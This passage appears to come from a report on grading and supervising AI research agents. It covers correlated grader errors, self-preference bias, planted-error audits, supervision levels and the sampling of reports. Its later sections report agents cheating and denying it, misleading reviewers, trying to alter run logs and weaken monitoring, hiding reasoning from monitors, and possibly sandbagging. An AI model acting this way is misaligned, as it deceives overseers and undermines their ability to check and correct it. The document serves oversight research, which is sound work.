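Some shared flaws are harder to see than a common grader model. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources: agents with the same training, reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same assumptions and methods. In their example, ten papers assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. Another commenter compares this to how banks priced bundles of mortgages before 2008. The banks had used data from years in which house prices only rose to estimate how often borrowers would default together. Each calculation looked reasonable, but the total was disastrously wrong when prices fell.

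A laboratory might hope to avoid the problem by using several grader models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that this helps less than one would expect. The errors of ten grader models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

independent ones. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of grader models with this correlation would be worth fewer than five (1/0.21). In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

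Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth about two independent votes and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve. Using a different kind of system may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of automatic judge. None of these studies involved grading alignment research, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

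### Grader models that favour their own work

Grader models can also be biased towards work like their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average, and the quality of the answers didn't explain the difference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detailed marking scheme doesn't remove the bias, which was stronger when a model recognised the work as its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favour work by other models from the same family.

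Some studies may overstate this bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own wrong answer because the question is hard and it can't tell which answer is right. A fair test would check whether it prefers its own wrong answers to equally wrong ones from a similar model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge selections from a shared list, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. The preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made the selection. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

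Removing names is therefore worthwhile but may not be enough for research reports, which contain many stylistic cues. A simple precaution is to have a model from another company regrade a sample, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did with Claude and GPT-6 Astra. If the two models disagree mostly about their own companies' agents, people should grade those agents' reports.

### Agents that recognise a test

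An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary work. Leike reports that Anthropic saw early signs of this and traced much of it in Claude Opus 4.5 to one set of training data. After Anthropic removed the data, the final model recognised tests much less often and behaved much better in them. If recognising tests had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, the model would probably have looked worse. Leike concludes that the effect is real but fairly small compared with the overall improvement in behaviour.

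This is reassuring, but it concerns one model, now a year old, and Anthropic may have changed other things at the same time. Leike says nothing definite about other companies' models. The tests also looked for bad behaviour such as blackmail, not careless research. Arcadia's agents did behave differently when a score was at stake, but in their case the scoring made the work worse.

A grader can give an agent the same finished project in two separate sessions, once as an ordinary request and once with an obvious sign that it is a test. If the agent reports its failures much more fully in the session marked as a test, its test results are a poor guide to its everyday work. Matching results are weaker evidence that its test results are a good guide, because the agent may have recognised both sessions as tests. The grader can also compare test results with a random sample of the agent's real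 tasks. An agent could also deliberately underperform, and its results would then understate its ability.

### What a grader can do

The planted flaws described earlier test whether an agent notices problems, but graders should also plant errors to test the reviewers. Carlsmith suggests putting deliberate mistakes into conceptual arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

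Suppose a grader plants 20 errors in a set of reports, and the reviewers find 16 of them (80%) along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 15 real errors (12/0.8), so the reviewers missed about three. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because planted errors are usually familiar. A better set of planted errors would include real mistakes by earlier agents that reviewers missed at first, such as the near-duplicate submissions in Arcadia's first run. Some of the errors should affect several studies at once, since reviewers who read one report at a time may never see those.

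The same planted errors can also show which reviewers miss different errors. Suppose a grader model finds 16 of the 20. A second copy that misses the same four adds nothing. A statistician who finds only 12, including three of those four, brings the total to 19. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before relying on a panel. A grader should choose a second reviewer who catches what the first one misses, even if the second is less accurate overall.

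For some tasks, nobody can build such a test because nobody knows the right answers. The grade should then be "not established" rather than a fail, because the agent may be doing the task well. Anthropic's automated researchers mostly avoided this problem by working on failures that already had benchmarks. In the honesty-training example, an agent could earn a normal grade for working out whether refusals explain the fall in deception, but its grade for judging whether the trained model will stay honest after release would be "not established", however convincing its arguments were.

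A grader could start to fill that gap with tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The experts supply the right answers, and the grader tests whether non-experts with AI help can reach them. Good results would be evidence that this method of checking works on difficult material, but not that it works where even the experts are wrong. The entry for judging honesty after release should therefore stay "not established" until somebody finds a way to test that case.

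## Matching oversight to the grade

After grading an agent, a laboratory still has to decide what to let it do and how closely to watch it. It can copy the format hospitals use when they entrust a trainee with a named task under a stated amount of supervision. For the agent that got level 2 for testing models for deception with prompts, the permission might read: "The agent may run these tests and interpret the results. Someone reruns one test in ten. A second person interprets one in five without seeing the agent's conclusion. The researcher chooses every next experiment." Where a grade is "not established", the agent can still do the work, but a person has to make the judgement and treat the agent's answer as a suggestion.

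### Supervision at each level

| Level | What a person checks | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Reruns experiments and traces the figures to their source | Before anyone relies on the result; every report at first, then a random sample | The researcher decides what to run and what the results mean |
| 2. Interpreting | Reads the results without the agent's conclusion, writes a separate one, and compares the two | Before other projects use the conclusion | The researcher decides which conclusion stands |
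| 3. Choosing the next experiment | The reason for the run and what each possible result would mean | Before any run above a cost limit; a sample of cheaper runs afterwards | The agent chooses cheap runs; the researcher approves costly ones |
| 4. Running a project | The plan, any changes to it, and the main results; a separate team replicates the central finding | At milestones set in advance; replication comes before anyone acts on the finding | The project's supervisor decides whether to continue; someone outside the project judges the replication |
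| 5. Proposing directions | The evidence for each ranked option and what the team would have to delay | At each planning round, and again when the chosen work has produced results | People choose among the options and approve the budget |

Each level keeps the checks from the levels below it, so a level 4 agent still needs occasional reruns. Nobody has tested this scheme as a whole, so a laboratory should expect to adjust it.

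The second reading at level 2 is blind because it is hard to think of a rival explanation after reading a fluent one. In the example experiment, the second reader would get only the four figures on deception and refusals. If the agent concludes that the model became more honest and the reader thinks refusals explain the change, they have found the question they need to settle. A blind reading takes much longer than approving a conclusion, so most teams could do it only for some reports.

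At level 3, a program should enforce the cost limit. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably know which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval, and they warn that users can lose interest and start approving requests without reading them. Users are more likely to read each request if the limit produces three a week than if it produces three an hour. The limit should cover the weekly total as well as each run, since cheap runs add up.

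The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a guide for scientists at Harvard, has people review and steer the work between stages and stay accountable for it. For a level 4 agent, the most valuable point for review is probably just after the first results, because everything later builds on them. The team that replicates the central finding should write its own code and use a different grader model. Otherwise it may repeat any mistake in the original work.

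At level 5, people who see only the agent's first choice can end up approving it without judging it themselves. A simple precaution is to show them the options in random order and reveal the agent's ranking only after they have made their own.

### What experienced users do

This scheme has people step in at particular points and lets the agent work alone in between. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, has the best data on how people supervise agents in everyday use. Much of it concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, but by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts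 from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, often called oversight by exception. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is small, at four interruptions per 100 turns, but its effect accumulates over a session. If interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 turns would rise from 64% to 85%.

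Experience may not be the cause. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. The study followed people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure how many errors users missed, which is what a research supervisor most needs to know.

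Oversight by exception works best when problems are visible while the agent is working. A script crash is easy to notice, but a wrong interpretation can look right until somebody thinks it through. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, and that users may change their habits more slowly where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it. Much alignment research takes that much expertise to check. A laboratory can reasonably supervise crash repairs by exception, but it should schedule time to read interpretations whether or not anything seems wrong.

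People may also supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

Agents make up for some of this by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. These questions are useful, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking them at the right moments. The agents that reproduced published papers could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that work is going well because the agent hasn't asked anything.

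Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from less friction, but its advice fits what Feng and colleagues say about careless approval.

### How many reports to read

Suppose a team's agents write 200 reports a week, ten of them seriously flawed, and the team has time to check 20. If it picks the 20 at random, the chance that they include at least one flawed report is

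1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191) ≈ 0.66.

The first fraction is the chance that one particular flawed report goes unread, the second is the chance that another does too, and so on for all ten.

The team has a 66% chance of reading at least one flawed report, but on average it reads only one of the ten. If reviewers notice only half of the flaws they read, the chance of catching any falls to about 40%. The team would have to read 51 reports to have a 95% chance of including a flawed one, and 180 to include nine of the ten on average. Random checks are therefore good for estimating how often reports are flawed, but they stop very few of the flawed ones.

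The alternative is to check by consequence, starting with the reports that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Suppose 12 of the 200 affect a decision that is costly or hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. The team reads all 12, plus eight of the others at random. If flaws are equally common in both groups, the two methods compare like this:

| | 20 at random | 12 by consequence, 8 at random |
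|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports read, on average | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of reading at least one flawed report | 66% | 66% |
| Chance that a flawed report on a major decision goes unread | 43% | None |
| Random reports read in four weeks | 80 | 32 |

When the team chooses which reports to check by how much an error would matter, it finds the most important flaws, though not more flaws overall. It also learns more slowly how often ordinary reports are wrong.

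It can also be hard to tell which reports are consequential. Thirty later experiments might depend on a dull report about the accuracy of a grader model. The team should count how many other results depend on each report. A person or a fixed rule should do the sorting, not the agent that wrote the reports. The eight random checks are still necessary because they can reveal sorting mistakes. When the team finds a flaw, it should search the unread reports for the same one, since a shared bug could account for several of the other nine.

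A flaw rate of 5% may be optimistic. More than 80% of the papers that agents wrote for Lee and colleagues failed the integrity check. At that rate, checking three random reports would almost always expose the problem. The team should then lower the agent's grade instead of trying to read faster.

It can also ask for fewer reports. *Agentic Auto-Research is Fuzz Testing* (2026) observes that research agents can generate experiments faster than researchers can validate them. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Cutting the output to 100 reports would let the team check twice as large a share without hiring anyone.

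### Skill and conduct

A research grade shows whether an agent's work is good enough, not whether the agent keeps to its instructions and permissions or truthfully reports what it did. A highly skilled agent can still behave badly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. These tests don't show how often agents cheat in alignment research. However, the agents in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures tried to mislead their reviewer eight times while producing very good methods.

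Several organisations have disclosed incidents this year in which agents went beyond their tasks. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases the agents' written reasoning still showed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

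Laboratories can't count on reasoning staying so easy to read. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to oversee. AISI then tracked what was happening in its tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

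凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. In simulations, recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

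These results show what models can do when instructed to, not how often they do it in ordinary work. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to go along with most of the simulated tests, even in a pre-release version with its safeguards off. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight during use matters all the more because developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

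An agent's written reasoning may be an incomplete record of why it chose an experiment, so a research supervisor should require a short statement of reasons before each important run and compare it with what the agent then does. Good conduct in a staged test is also weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere, because the agent may suspect it is being tested. In 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

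A laboratory should therefore decide how closely to watch an agent's conduct based on the agent's access and the stakes of its work. A level 1 agent that can change training code needs closer watching than a level 5 agent that can only read project records and write a memo. A high grade is no reason to watch less, since it usually comes with more access and fewer people checking each step. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work, and it lists AI safety research among the high-stakes settings.

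Most of this monitoring has to be automatic. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build the monitors from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims about the monitors, such as the claim that they cover every internal use of agents.

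### Raising, lowering and renewing a grade

A laboratory should raise a grade by one level at a time, for one kind of task. Before it gives an agent permission to make a decision, it can test the agent's judgement in a shadow period. The level 2 agent in the earlier example would record which experiment it would run next, and the researcher would make the real choice without seeing the agent's. After 30 or 40 choices, experienced researchers could compare the two sets without knowing which was the agent's.

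The pass mark and the disqualifying failures are the same as for any other grade. Somebody who doesn't need the work done quickly should make the final decision on promotion, because busy supervisors, like those on hospital wards, may hand over tasks just to get them done. After the promotion, people should check all the agent's new decisions for a while before switching to checking only a sample.

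Lowering a grade should be much quicker than raising one. Any reviewer should be able to do it after a single disqualifying failure, before anyone has determined whether the agent meant to mislead. The new grade should apply to every copy with the same model and software. Somebody should also check the agent's earlier reports for the same fault. If the agent acted outside its permissions, the laboratory should remove the access involved at once, however good the research was.

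The team should be more patient with milder faults, because one poor sample may be bad luck. It can double the number of checks and lower the grade if the next sample is also poor.

AISI's response to the August incident is a useful precedent for restoring permission. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations. It made the changes and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder to drift back to old habits. But these changes were to the agents' surroundings, so they can justify giving access back, whereas an agent that lost its grade for misreporting results has to show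 that it now reports them accurately.

Grades also need renewing when the agent or its work changes:

| Change | What happens to the grade | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Every grade becomes provisional, and a person checks every report | Levels 1 and 2 first, with some new planted flaws; then a shadow period for level 3; levels 4 and 5 need new projects and proposals |
| New software, standard prompt or store of past lessons | The grade stays provisional until the agent passes a short retest | A fixed set of earlier tasks, plus a few new ones |
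| New tool or wider access | The grade stands only for work that doesn't use it | Tasks that use the tool; the laboratory also sets up monitoring before the agent gets access |
| New kind of task | The agent has no grade for it | All levels from the beginning |
| New reviewers or grader model | The grade stands for now | Old work that the previous reviewers scored, to see whether the standard has moved |

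Feng and colleagues would similarly allow a faster renewal of an agent's certificate after a minor update. But a short retest can miss a lot. If a new model reports 20 experiments without a serious error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The laboratory should return to random sampling gradually, even after a perfect retest.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a report has a probability *p* of a serious flaw, a reviewer notices such a flaw with probability *d*, and checking takes *c* hours. The check saves time on average if an unnoticed flaw would cost more than

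*c* / (*p* × *d*)

hours. With a flaw rate of 5%, a reviewer who notices half of the flaws and one hour per check, the answer is 40 hours. A flawed pilot experiment that an agent can repeat overnight costs much less than that, so most pilots don't need a check for their own sake. A flaw that sends two researchers in the wrong direction for a month costs about 320 hours, so the check is clearly worth it.

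This formula leaves out the drawbacks of too much supervision. People who have to approve everything may stop reading carefully, and Feng and colleagues note that a user who doesn't understand very complex material can make an agent's work worse by intervening. More independence doesn't necessarily worsen results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and software improved over the same period, so this doesn't show that intervening less caused the improvement.

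The harms of too little supervision are easier to overlook. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A team could save hundreds of hours this year but have nobody who can judge a level 2 report next year. Having each researcher occasionally run and interpret an experiment without an agent would help prevent this, although it would look inefficient.

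Too much checking is also easier to correct than too little. A team that checks too much notices the delay and can cut back within a week, but one that checks too little may learn of its mistake only after releasing a model based on a false result. The formula counts hours, which represent that loss poorly. For cheap experiments that anyone can repeat, it makes sense to err on the side of too little supervision. For any work that supports a decision to release a model or weaken its oversight, a laboratory should check more than the formula suggests, even if this slows down good research.
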